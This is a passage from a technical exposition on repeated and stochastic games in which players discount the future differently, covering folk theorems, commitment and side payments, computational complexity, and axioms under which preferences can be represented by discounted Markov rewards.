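Let the impatient player take everything in the first two rounds and the patient player everything afterwards. The payoffs are

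impatient player: (1 − 0.5)(1 + 0.5) = 0.75

patient player: 0.9² = 0.81

The two payoffs add up to 1.56, although the shares in any single round add up to 1. If every round were divided the same way, an impatient player who got 0.75 would leave only 0.25 for the other. The total can exceed 1 because the first two rounds carry 75 per cent of the total weight for the impatient player and only 19 per cent for the patient one. If the patient player collected first instead, the impatient player would get 0.25 and the patient one 0.19.

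| Opening rounds for the impatient player | Its payoff | Patient player's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.729 | 1.604 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.656 | 1.594 |

The sum peaks at three opening rounds, but this depends on the rescaling. In the original discounted sums, a unit in the first round counts equally for both players, and every later unit counts more for the patient player. The advantage over a constant division does not depend on the scale. Both players prefer the plan with two opening rounds to an even split in every round, which is worth 0.5 to each on the rescaled measure.

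An analyst who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 for both players would value the impatient player's part of that plan at 0.19 and expect that player to hold out for the even split.

### The folk theorem for equally patient players

Nothing so far explains why the impatient player would give up the unit from the third round on. Stationary policies cannot produce this change, because in a game with one state they use the same action probabilities in every round. A stationary equilibrium therefore repeats an equilibrium of the one-round game, and the discount factors have no effect on it. Agreements that change over time or respond to past actions need policies with memory. The folk theorem describes what equilibria in such policies can achieve. It got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew the result before anyone had published it.

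Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, illustrate it with an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 defects | 4 and 2 | 9 and 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0 and 7 | 5 and 5 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. By always defecting, player 1 can guarantee at least 4 per round and player 2 at least 2. These are their minmax payoffs, so neither player can get less in any equilibrium.

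If the players share a discount factor, each round has the same weight for both, so their payoffs in the repeated game are a weighted average of the four pairs in the table. The set of all such averages is the feasible set. According to the folk theorem, every feasible pair that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs is an equilibrium payoff if the common factor is close enough to 1.

The simplest proof uses a threat. Both players follow the agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then they defect forever. If the plan is to cooperate in every round, player 1 can get 9 once by defecting and 4 per round afterwards. It has no reason to do so if

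9(1 − γ_1) + 4γ_1 ≤ 5, that is, if γ_1 ≥ 0.8.

For player 2, who can get 7 once and 2 afterwards, the condition is γ_2 ≥ 0.4. As in the fishery, each player's condition depends only on their own discount factor. Constant cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for γ = (0.9, 0.5) but not for γ = (0.5, 0.9), even though the average discount factor is the same.

Other payoffs require the players to vary their actions over time. For example, to reach payoffs of 5.7 and 4.125, only player 1 must defect in rounds that carry 17.5 per cent of the total discounted weight, and both players must cooperate in the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh construct a suitable sequence, backed by the same threat, for players who share a discount factor of about 0.731 or higher.

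### Trades that no equilibrium can support

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, found that unequal discount factors enlarge the feasible set, because the players can trade early payoffs for late ones. But many of the new payoff pairs are not equilibrium payoffs, however patient the players are, even when both get more than their minmax payoffs.

"However patient" needs a definition when the players have two different discount factors. Lehrer and Pauzner let both factors approach 1 while keeping the ratio of their logarithms fixed, which is equivalent to shortening the rounds. If each round of the division game is cut into ten, the factors become about 0.990 and 0.933. If the impatient player takes the first twenty short rounds and the patient player takes the rest, they still get 0.75 and 0.81 respectively. The gain from trade therefore does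 not disappear as the factors approach 1.

Suppose that in every round of the division game, both players name a division of the unit. If they name the same one, they carry it out, and if not, each gets 0.2. The plan then fails, even though its payoffs of 0.75 and 0.81 exceed each player's minmax payoff of 0.2. From the third round on, it gives the impatient player nothing, and that player can get 0.2 per round by disagreeing. The patient player cannot take back the first two units, and its worst threat, permanent disagreement, is better for the impatient player than complying. Greater patience doesn't help, because complying gives the impatient player less than disagreeing in every remaining round. The patient player can foresee this, so it will not give up the first two rounds.

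An equilibrium must therefore leave each player with at least its minmax payoff at every point in play. A smaller trade in the division game satisfies this condition. If the impatient player keeps 0.2 from the third round on, its payoff is 0.8, the patient player's is 0.648, and neither ever gains by disagreeing.

The same condition limits what the patient player can get from any trade. Averaging the impatient player's receipts with the patient player's discount weights gives a weighted average of the impatient player's own payoffs counted from the first round, from the second, from the third and so on. For γ = (0.9, 0.5), the weights on these payoffs are 0.2, 0.08, 0.072 and so on, each after the second being 0.9 times the one before. They are positive because the patient player's discount factor is larger. In equilibrium, each of these payoffs is at least 0.2, so their average is too. The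 players share only one unit per round, so the patient player gets at most 0.8. The more patient player therefore cannot get a payoff of 0.81 at any pair of discount factors.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dasgupta and Ghosh show that for suitable discount factors the players can reach any pair of payoffs strictly between 0 and 9 for player 1 and between 0 and 7 for player 2. Both can come close to their best outcomes at once, for example with payoffs of 8.9 and 6.9, but that pair is never an equilibrium payoff. By the averaging argument, if player 2 is more patient, its equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 5.4, the most it can get in the ordinary feasible set while player 1 gets 4. If player 1 is more patient, its equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 7.4, the most it can get in that set while player 2 gets 2. If they are equally patient, the pair is not feasible.

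Dasgupta and Ghosh also show which payoffs the players can sustain when both are patient enough and one is much more patient than the other.

| Much more patient player | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | between 4 and 9 | between 2 and 5.4 |
| Player 1 | between 4 and 7.4 | between 2 and 7 |

Their equilibria for the new payoffs begin with a limited number of rounds that favour the impatient player and then settle permanently on payoffs inside the ordinary region. If someone deviates during the opening rounds, the players punish the deviation and then resume where they left off. Any payoff pair strictly inside the ordinary region, with both players above their minmax payoffs, also remains an equilibrium payoff if both discount factors are high enough, whatever the ratio between the players' impatience.

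### Coins, more players and a laboratory test

Lehrer and Pauzner let their players coordinate on a public coin toss. *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2008) shows that the coin toss makes a difference, although Lehrer and Pauzner took it to be a harmless convenience. Salonen and Vartiainen use a version of the division game in which the unit is an indivisible prize and there is no coin.

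With γ = (0.9, 0.5), the impatient player values the first prize exactly as much as all later prizes together. If two allocations give the first prize to different players, the impatient player can be indifferent between them only if it gets just the first prize in one and everything except the first prize in the other. The patient player values these allocations at 0.9 and 0.1, so no payoff pair can be reached both by giving the first prize to the patient player and by giving it to the impatient one. The reachable pairs therefore fall into two separate pieces. Each piece splits again at the next round, and so on without end, leaving a set of points no two of which are connected. Allocating prizes by coin flip or making them divisible would fill the gaps.

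Salonen and Vartiainen worried that folk theorems might fail without a coin, because the strategies in the proofs often have to produce exact future payoffs. Dasgupta and Ghosh's result for the inside of the ordinary region does not use a coin, so their worry does not apply there.

Chen and Takahashi (2012) extended the analysis to more than two players and showed that the players can sustain a sequence of joint actions if each player's future payoff always exceeds their minmax payoff by some fixed margin. Sugaya (2015) also covered players who observe each other's actions imperfectly, and showed that when players are patient, the equilibrium payoffs are essentially those that give every player at least their minmax payoff throughout play. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that Sugaya's methods provide no way to calculate this set, which limits their use in ruling out predictions for a particular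 game. For two players, Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that a longer horizon generally enlarges the feasible set, because it gives the players more ways to trade over time.

A folk theorem that fails when players are equally patient can hold when their patience differs. If equally patient players always receive the same payoff, they cannot punish one player without punishing themselves equally, and some payoffs above the minmax level are not equilibrium payoffs. Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas showed in 2011 that these can become equilibrium payoffs when the players have different discount factors. Players who discount the same stream of payoffs differently do not rank all streams the same way, so a punishment can hurt one player more than another.

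In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people find these trades. In each round, two participants could talk and then try to coordinate in one of two ways, each favouring a different player. If they succeeded, the favoured player earned 6 points and the other earned 1. If they failed, both earned nothing. The experimenters created discount factors by ending the game at random for each player separately. In one treatment, one player had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round and the other had a 30 per cent chance.

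In that treatment, 93 per cent of the later games followed the predicted pattern, in which the impatient player got 6 points in each of the first few rounds, usually two or three, and the patient player got 6 in every round afterwards. When both players had a continuation probability of 90 per cent, they took turns in 91 per cent of the games. When the probabilities were 40 and 30 per cent, only 22 per cent of pairs made the trade and 39 per cent took turns, so a small difference in patience mainly determined who went first.

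The experiment is good evidence that people recognise the gains from trade. It provides little evidence about Lehrer and Pauzner's obstacle, because both ways of coordinating are equilibria of the one-round game. A player who refused to coordinate would lose its own points in that round. So, unlike in the division game, the impatient player never had to accept less than it could get by breaking the agreement.

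### When every gain is the other player's loss

The players in these games have some common interest even in a single round, except when they are purely dividing a unit. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each step looks like pure conflict. At every step, a player called Min pays a player called Max an amount that may be negative. Max maximises his discounted sum of payments and Min minimises hers, but Max is more patient.

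Both players can gain from a loan, as in the earlier exchange of one unit for 1.5, so the game is not zero-sum. Suppose Max pays Min 1 now and Min pays back 2 at the next step. With discount factors of 0.9 for Max and 0.1 for Min, Max gains −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and Min gains 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

In a repeated game, however, the players cannot achieve this gain in equilibrium. Carmona and Carvalho (2016) proved in *Repeated two-person zero-sum games with unequal discounting and private monitoring* that each player gets exactly the one-round minmax payoff in every sequential equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium for players with private information. This holds even if the discount factors differ and change over time.

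When the players observe each other's actions and have constant discount factors, the averaging argument from the division game gives the same result. Let v be the payment per round that Max can secure and that Min can hold him to. In equilibrium, the average payment Min expects from any point on, under her own weights, is at most v. The average under Max's weights is therefore also at most v. Since Max can always secure v, he gets exactly v from every point on, so the expected payment in each round must be v. No loan takes place because Min would not repay it.

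Private knowledge about the game can change this. Agranov and colleagues cite Lehrer and Yariv's finding that, in repeated games where only one player knows the true payoffs, trades over time can occur in equilibrium even when each round is zero-sum.

### What Max gains by committing himself

In Bahmani and colleagues' first example, there are several states and each choice belongs to one player.

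| State | Who chooses | Action | Payment from Min to Max | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Min | wait | 0 | Start |
| Start | Min | enter | 0 | Fork |
| Fork | Max | return | −1 | Start |
| Fork | Max | collect | 1 | Toll |
| Toll | nobody | | 1 | Toll |

The discount factors are again 0.9 for Max and 0.1 for Min. If Max collects at the fork, he receives 1 at that step and at every later one. Discounted to the fork, these rewards are worth 10 to Max and −10/9 to Min.

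If Min announces her policy first, she waits forever and both get 0. If she entered, Max would collect, and she would lose 0.1 × 10/9 = 1/9.

If Max commits himself first, he can do better. He promises to return with probability p whenever play reaches the fork, and to collect otherwise. Returning gives Min 1, so entering costs her nothing on balance if

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 10/9, that is, if p = 10/19.

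She is then indifferent between waiting and entering, and the usual convention is that she does what Max prefers. His value V from the start satisfies

V = 0.9[p(−1 + 0.9V) + (1 − p) × 10],

which gives V = 720/109, or about 6.6. If p were any lower, Min would wait and he would get 0. A slightly higher p would give her a strict reason to enter and would cost him only a little.

Max does even better with a side payment. He offers to pay Min 1/9 at the start if she enters, and then collects with certainty. She breaks even, and he gets 9 − 1/9, or about 8.89.

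| Arrangement | Max's payoff | Min's net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Min announces first | 0 | 0 |
| Max commits first | 6.6 | 0 |
| Max commits and pays 1/9 | 8.89 | 0 |

Bahmani and colleagues conclude that their games are not determined, meaning that what Max gets can depend on who announces a policy first. In a zero-sum game with a common discount factor, the order would not matter, because Shapley's theorem gives such a game a single value.

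Max's gain depends on a commitment that he would like to break if play reaches the fork. Collecting there is worth 10 to him, while returning is worth at most −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, since 9 is the most he can get from the start. Without a way to bind himself, he would always collect, so Min would wait. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader, here Max, commits to a policy first, and the follower plays a best response to it. In an incentive Stackelberg equilibrium, which adds side payments, the follower accepts or rejects the whole proposal before the first move. If she rejects, she expects to get what she could secure against a hostile leader.

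Both concepts require something that enforces the leader's promise, such as a contract or a program he cannot change. Bahmani and colleagues make Max the leader because a more patient player has a longer planning horizon. But patience doesn't give a player the power to commit, so an analyst has to show separately that Max can commit before predicting a payoff of 6.6.

### A leader who needs memory

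A stationary policy is always good enough as a reply to stationary policies, but a leader choosing a commitment may need memory, as Bahmani and colleagues' second example shows. In that example, Max's discount factor is still 0.9, and Min's is now 2/3.

With probability 1/2, play moves directly to Max's state. Otherwise it moves to Min's state, where she can either end the game without payment or take 1 from Max and move play to his state. In his state, Max can either end the game or collect 1 at every later step.

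If Min takes the 1, Max starts collecting two steps later. At her discount factor, her loss from that stream is (2/3)²/(1 − 2/3) = 4/3, which is more than 1, so she refuses if Max is certain to collect. If he collects with probability 3/4, her expected loss is exactly 1 and she is willing to take the 1. But when play comes directly to Max's state, Min has no choice to make, and Max does worse by collecting with probability less than 1.

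| What Max does in his state | Min's choice | Max's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always collects | Ends the game | 4.05 |
| Always collects with probability 3/4 | Takes the 1 | 5.32 |
| Collects with certainty if play came directly, with probability 3/4 if it came through Min's state | Takes the 1 | 6.33 |

The best commitment without memory gives Max 5.32, about 1 less than the commitment with memory. To get the higher payoff, Max only needs a policy that depends on the state and the step number, because play reaches his state at step 1 if it comes directly and at step 2 if it comes through Min's state. Bahmani and colleagues call this kind of policy a counting strategy.

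A side payment makes even this unnecessary in the example. If Max pays Min 1/9 at the start, Min can agree to take the 1 and Max can always collect. Her total cost is the same as if she had refused the proposal, and his payoff rises to 7.13.

### How hard the best commitment is to compute

Bahmani and colleagues prove that restricting players to simple policies can make the problem harder. Without side payments, it is NP-hard to decide whether Max can get at least 0 in a Stackelberg equilibrium, for both stationary and counting strategies. No known method solves all NP-hard problems quickly. For stationary policies without randomisation, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is also easy to check.

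The problem remains NP-complete with side payments if policies must be stationary and deterministic. In the proof, Max can give up 0.6 in certain states to save Min 3.6, which reduces the side payment she requires. With discount factors of 2/3 for Max and 1/3 for Min, the ratio of Min's saving to Max's loss starts at 6 and halves with every step of delay. The concession is therefore worthwhile at step 2, where the ratio is 1.5, but not at step 3, where it is 0.75. A stationary policy must make the same choice at both steps. By linking many such states, Bahmani and colleagues turn Max's search for the best compromise into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, a standard NP-complete problem.

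If side payments are possible and the players may use any policies, the difficulty largely disappears. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary zero-sum game with Min's discount factor to find what she could secure by rejecting the proposal.
2. Find the plan that would be best for Max if he controlled both players, choosing the one that costs Min least if several are equally good for him.
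3. Calculate the step after which no concession to Min is worth its cost to Max.
4. Use linear programming to choose the actions before that step, and the side payment.

A concession at step k is worth making only if γ_Min^k times Min's saving exceeds γ_Max^k times Max's loss. Because γ_Min is smaller, no concession meets this condition after some step, and from then on the players follow the plan from the second item. Before then, their actions depend only on the state and the step number. If the discount factors are not too close together, the problem lies in the class UP ∩ co-UP, like the ordinary zero-sum game in the first item. Problems in this class have short, unique proofs for both yes and no answers, and most computer scientists doubt that any of them is NP-hard.

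The condition on the factors matters in practice because the adjustment period is longer when the factors are close. In a pursuit game on a 10 by 10 grid, it lasted 2 steps for factors of 0.9 and 0.1, and 17 steps for 0.55 and 0.50. In a robot-in-a-hallway game on an 8 by 8 grid, the closer pair required 35 steps, and the program did not finish within ten minutes. If the factors were equal, the problem would be an ordinary zero-sum game, so an analyst is most tempted to ignore the difference when the factors are close, which is also when the algorithm has the most difficulty.

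### Why a stationary equilibrium still exists

The loss of a single value is consistent with Fink's theorem, which guarantees only a stationary equilibrium. A value in Shapley's sense is a payoff that Max can guarantee himself and that Min can stop him from exceeding, so it does not matter who announces a policy first. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium yields this value. When the discount factors differ, an equilibrium still exists, but a player may be able to get more than the equilibrium payoff by committing to a policy first.

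The game with the fork has an equilibrium of this kind, in which Min always waits and Max would always collect. If Min entered, she would lose 1/9. Max cannot gain by changing his policy while she waits, because play never reaches the fork. This profile is also a Markov perfect equilibrium, since collecting would be his best action if play reached the fork. Every other Nash equilibrium also has a payoff of 0, because Max would collect at any fork that play reached, so Min would do better to wait. In the game that requires memory, the stationary equilibrium is in the first row of the table and gives Max a payoff of 4.05.

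Fink's theorem already covered asymmetrically discounted stochastic games, although Bahmani and colleagues describe these games as previously unstudied and credit Fink with a result about repeated games. Their new results therefore concern commitment, side payments and computation.

### Rescaling to a common discount factor

One might hope to restore the standard model by changing the units in which one player's utility is measured. Algebraically this is easy. Player 2's discounted sum can be written with player 1's factor as

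Σ γ_2^t U_2(s_t, a_t) = Σ γ_1^t [(γ_2/γ_1)^t U_2(s_t, a_t)].

Both players now have the discount factor γ_1, and every policy profile has the same value from the start as before. But player 2's utility is now multiplied by (γ_2/γ_1)^t, which changes with time. For γ = (0.9, 0.5), this multiplier is 1 at step 0, 0.56 at step 1, 0.31 at step 2 and 0.003 at step 10. The definition of a Markov game requires the same action in the same state to have the same utility at every step, and this is no longer true for player 2. A constant change of units cannot produce this multiplier, because it would multiply the utilities of all steps by the same number.

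In Bahmani and colleagues' games, the rescaling restores a common discount factor, but the payments no longer sum to zero. With discount factors of 0.9 for Max and 0.1 for Min, it multiplies Min's payments at step t by (1/9)^t. In the loan, the repayment of 2 at the next step still brings Max 2 but costs Min only 2/9 in the new units.

The players could include the step number in the state, which would make the rescaled utility a function of the state and the actions. A game with a fixed last round often includes it anyway, and there the rescaling does little harm. In a game without end, adding the step number makes a finite set of states infinite. Converting to the larger factor keeps the utilities bounded, so an equilibrium still exists by Fink's remark about countably many states, but its policies may depend on the step number. Applying his theorem to the original game, with its two discount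 factors, gives an equilibrium whose policies depend only on the original state.

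## Which preferences a discounted sum of rewards can represent

Rescaling agent 2's utility by (γ_2/γ_1)^t changed the numbers in its discounted sum but not its preferences. The sum is only a representation of an agent's preferences, and some preferences may not be representable this way. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that they all are. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: any goal amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which preferences make the hypothesis true, but neither confirm nor reject it. If an agent in a Markov game has other preferences, no choice of U_i and γ_i represents them, and the standard formula yields equilibria of a different game, in which that agent's preferences have been replaced by ones the formula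 can represent.

### Four axioms about risk

Bowling and colleagues treat an agent's goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of one step's observation and action. A lottery might give an even chance of ten steps of mutual restraint or an immediate collapse. The environment and the other agents' policies determine which lotteries the agent can choose from, but they do not affect how it ranks them. This separation is necessary in a game because comparing agent i's best responses to different policies requires a ranking that stays the same when the other agents change their policies.

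John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such rankings in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
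- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if some function u gives each history a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. To find these numbers, one can assign 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a third history and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best history and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third history gets 0.7.

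The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, because multiplying u by a positive constant or adding any constant doesn't change the ranking. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences it helps represent.

The four axioms alone make the reward hypothesis true in a trivial sense. If the reward at each step is defined as the increase in u from adding that step to the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may then depend on the entire history up to that step. The utility U_i(s, a) in a Markov game is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and the four axioms do not guarantee that a Markov reward can represent the preferences.

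### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom concerns delay. Let t be a transition, such as a day spent in harbour, and let t·A be the history A with t placed before it. Temporal γ-indifference requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

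If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between A and B, and they differ only in whether the day in harbour delays A or B. The agent must be indifferent between the lotteries, even if it much prefers A to B. If γ(t) = 0.5, the delayed history has probability 2/3 and the undelayed one has probability 1/3. Delay halves a history's worth, so a 2/3 chance of getting A late is worth as much as a 1/3 chance of getting it at once. The same is true of B, so the two lotteries are again equally good.

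The discounted sum follows in a few lines. Give the empty history utility 0, and define the reward r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. The two lotteries must have the same expected utility, so

[u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0] / (1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(h)] / (1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

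Applying this formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t_1) + γ(t_1)r(t_2) + γ(t_1)γ(t_2)r(t_3). Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the five axioms, so the axioms describe exactly the preferences that a Markov reward with such discounting can represent. Setting the utility of the empty history to 0 rules out adding a constant, so the agent's preferences determine its reward function up to a positive scale factor.

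These results concern finite histories, but play in a Markov game never ends. Bowling and colleagues say that an agent prefers one policy to another if it prefers the first policy's histories to the second's at every length beyond some point. If γ(t) = 1 for every transition, this ranks the policies by their long-run average payoffs whenever those averages differ.

### Why the discount factor need not be constant

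In the derivation, γ(t) may differ between transitions. This is reasonable if steps differ in length, since a winter in harbour delays later catches more than a day at sea. A factor of 0 means nothing after the transition matters, as at the end of a game. In a Markov game, the transition can include the other agents' actions, so an agent could discount the future more heavily after a partner takes than after it shows restraint. The constant γ_i of the standard definition is a further restriction, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) obtain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* by requiring a single γ to satisfy the fifth axiom for all transitions.

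In the fishery, the restriction does not exclude any behaviour. Only mutual restraint leads to a future with any value, so each agent's behaviour depends only on its discount factor for that transition.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of preferences that no constant discount factor can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also gives values to plans in which the agent jumps after a while. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards that fit these other plans make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. This happens because, with a constant factor, the only free number for a step on a path is its reward, which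 has to fit both the value of staying one step longer and the value of staying forever. A factor that varies with the state and action provides a second free number.

As a partial repair, Pitis shows how to choose rewards for any constant γ that make the agent's best policy optimal and give it the right value, but these rewards may rank inferior policies wrongly. This is risky in a Markov game because the best policy depends on what the other agents do. Rewards that reproduce agent i's best response to one set of policies may imply the wrong response to another.

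Pitis's preferences are about prospects, which are pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there, and he needs three axioms besides the usual four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add only one to the usual four. This axiom, memorylessness, requires the agent to rank future lotteries the same way whatever came before. Then u(t·h) and u(h) rank all lotteries over h identically, so they can differ only by a positive multiple, which is the discount factor, and an added constant, which is the reward. Memorylessness allows the discount factor to exceed 1, as do Pitis's axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that their own axiom adds only the upper limit of 1.

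| Added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Nothing | any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference (Bowling and colleagues) | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| The same with one γ for all transitions (Shakerinava and colleagues) | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | r(t) + u(h) |

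Additivity, in the last row, lets an agent optimise one part of a history while ignoring any part that is already settled. It gives an undiscounted sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover discounting by adding a chance of stopping at every step, as Shapley did.

### Acceptable policies that no reward can single out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and six colleagues fixed an environment, divided its policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and looked for a Markov reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. If only one policy is acceptable, a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes and −1 for any other action gives it the highest value, provided that every other policy differs from it in some state that the agent reaches. If several policies are acceptable, there may be no suitable reward, even if every two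 policies differ in some state that the agent reaches.

Suppose a boat visits two harbours in turn and should buy fuel at exactly one of them. Buying does not change where the boat goes next. Under any Markov reward, buying at the first harbour adds some amount x to the boat's value and buying at the second adds some amount y, whatever it does at the other. Each purchase alone must be better than buying nothing, so x and y must both be positive. But then buying at both harbours is worth x + y, more than either purchase alone, although it is unacceptable. (Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem as if such a set existed in every finite environment. An environment with only one policy is a clear exception.)

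Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the fifth axiom, because what the boat should do at the second harbour depends on what it did at the first. Adding a fuel gauge to the state solves the problem. Researchers also study how much of the past a state has to record. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for preferences that depend on the full history and uses the resulting recursive utility to look for a smaller state.

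In another of the 2021 examples, two policies differ only in what they do in a state that play never reaches, and just one is acceptable. Both produce the same histories, so an agent whose preferences are over histories must be indifferent between them, and enlarging the reward function would not change this.

### Caring about what others get and about what they intend

Each agent in a Markov game can satisfy the five axioms separately, with its own rewards and discount factors. The axioms do not require agents to be selfish. Agent j's reward depends on the state and the joint action, so if agent i observes both, U_i = r_i + w r_j is an ordinary Markov reward for any weight w. This form includes the altruistic and competitive players of interdependence theory. If an agent never learns what the others receive, its history does not contain this combined reward, and it would need some other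 evidence of it.

A discounted sum of rewards cannot represent the preferences of an agent that cares about the others' policies. For example, agent 1 might get 2 from restraining in the fishery at this step, plus a satisfaction worth 1 if its partner is dependable. The step is then worth 3 to agent 1 if agent 2 is certain to restrain, and 2 if agent 2 is certain to take. If agent 2 tosses a coin to decide, it is not dependable even when it happens to restrain, so the step is still worth 2. An expected utility over histories would have to assign the coin toss the average, 2.5. No reward for individual outcomes can therefore reproduce all three values, however many of agent 2's actions it depends on.

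Pitis raises a related doubt about ranking histories. A history may include a risk that did not materialise, and it is unclear whether the agent should judge what happened or what could have happened. This is one reason he uses prospects, which still contain the risk. But his prospects contain only the agent's own policy. In a game, agent 1 would also have to rank agent 2's policies, including what agent 2 would do in situations that never occur.

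An agent can attach utility to observable evidence of another agent's intention, because that evidence is part of the history. For example, agent 2 might publicly sign a contract or toss its coin in front of agent 1. An analyst who wants to include resentment or trust in a Markov game therefore has to specify which recorded events produce it.

### Goals held by an agent and goals held by its designer

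So far, the reward has represented the preferences of the agent that maximises it. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals. With objective goals, a designer has the preferences and builds or trains an agent to pursue them. The designer may observe more than the agent. If a fisheries agency can measure the fish stock but its boats cannot, the agency can give the boats a reward that depends on the stock and that they could not have calculated from their own observations.

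The axioms then show that a reward represents the designer's preferences, but this extrinsic reward is the agent's utility only if the agent ranks histories as the designer does. That may be true by construction for a program that computes an optimal policy from the reward, but it is an empirical claim for a person whom an experimenter pays or a trained program that may have learned to pursue something else. Designers who compute the equilibria of the game in rewards therefore learn what would happen if every agent had adopted its assigned goal.

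The designer and the agent can also both discount the same rewards by mistake. In Bowling and colleagues' version, the designer discounts the rewards before passing them on, and the agent only adds them up. Suppose a designer with γ = 0.5 wants mutual restraint in the fishery, which is stable for discount factors of at least 1/3. If the agents apply their own factor of 0.5 to the already discounted rewards, their effective factor is 0.25, which is below 1/3, so both take.

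### Adding one agent's value to another's

Each agent's preferences determine its reward only up to a positive scale factor, which can differ between agents. Changing these factors doesn't affect the equilibria, but it can change which outcome has the highest total value across agents.

In the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.2), mutual restraint has value 20 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2, for a total of 22.5. If agent 2 takes while agent 1 restrains, the values are 2 and 3, for a total of 5. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by 100 represents the same preferences but changes the totals to 270 and 302. Mutual restraint has the lower total whenever the multiplier exceeds 36. The five axioms give no reason to prefer one multiplier to another, so anyone who adds the agents' values needs some other basis for comparing them.

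John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not supply one either. It concerns a planner who satisfies the four axioms and is indifferent between two options whenever every agent is, a condition known as Pareto indifference. The planner's value must then be

V_planner = c + w_1V_1 + w_2V_2,

where c, w_1 and w_2 are constants. The weights are necessary, but the theorem leaves their size open. Even their sign is open unless the planner must also prefer whatever all agents prefer.

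*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) combines Harsanyi's theorem with dynamic consistency, which requires a planner to rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. If the agents' discount factors can differ and every agent's preferences are given some weight, no planner can satisfy both Harsanyi's conditions and dynamic consistency.

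For example, a planner might give equal weight to two agents with discount factors γ = (0.9, 0.5) and choose between providing 2 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2.

| | 2 for agent 1 | 3 for agent 2 | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both available now | 2 | 3 | agent 2 |
| Both available one step later | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | agent 1 |

Today the planner decides to give 2 to agent 1 tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it gives 3 to agent 2 instead, with the same weights. No single discount factor γ describes the planner, because multiplying 2 and 3 by the same positive number cannot reverse their order.

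The general argument is similar. Suppose agent 2 is indifferent between two plans for tomorrow, but agent 1 is not. Today's difference in value between the plans comes entirely from agent 1, so the planner must discount by γ_1. If instead only agent 1 is indifferent, the planner must discount by γ_2. A single discount factor can meet both requirements only if γ_1 = γ_2. Pitis proves this for discount factors that depend on the state and action, which include constant factors as a special case.

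### Where the problem arises in a Markov game

The same conflict can occur within one person. In an example Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, someone chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
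| Work forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
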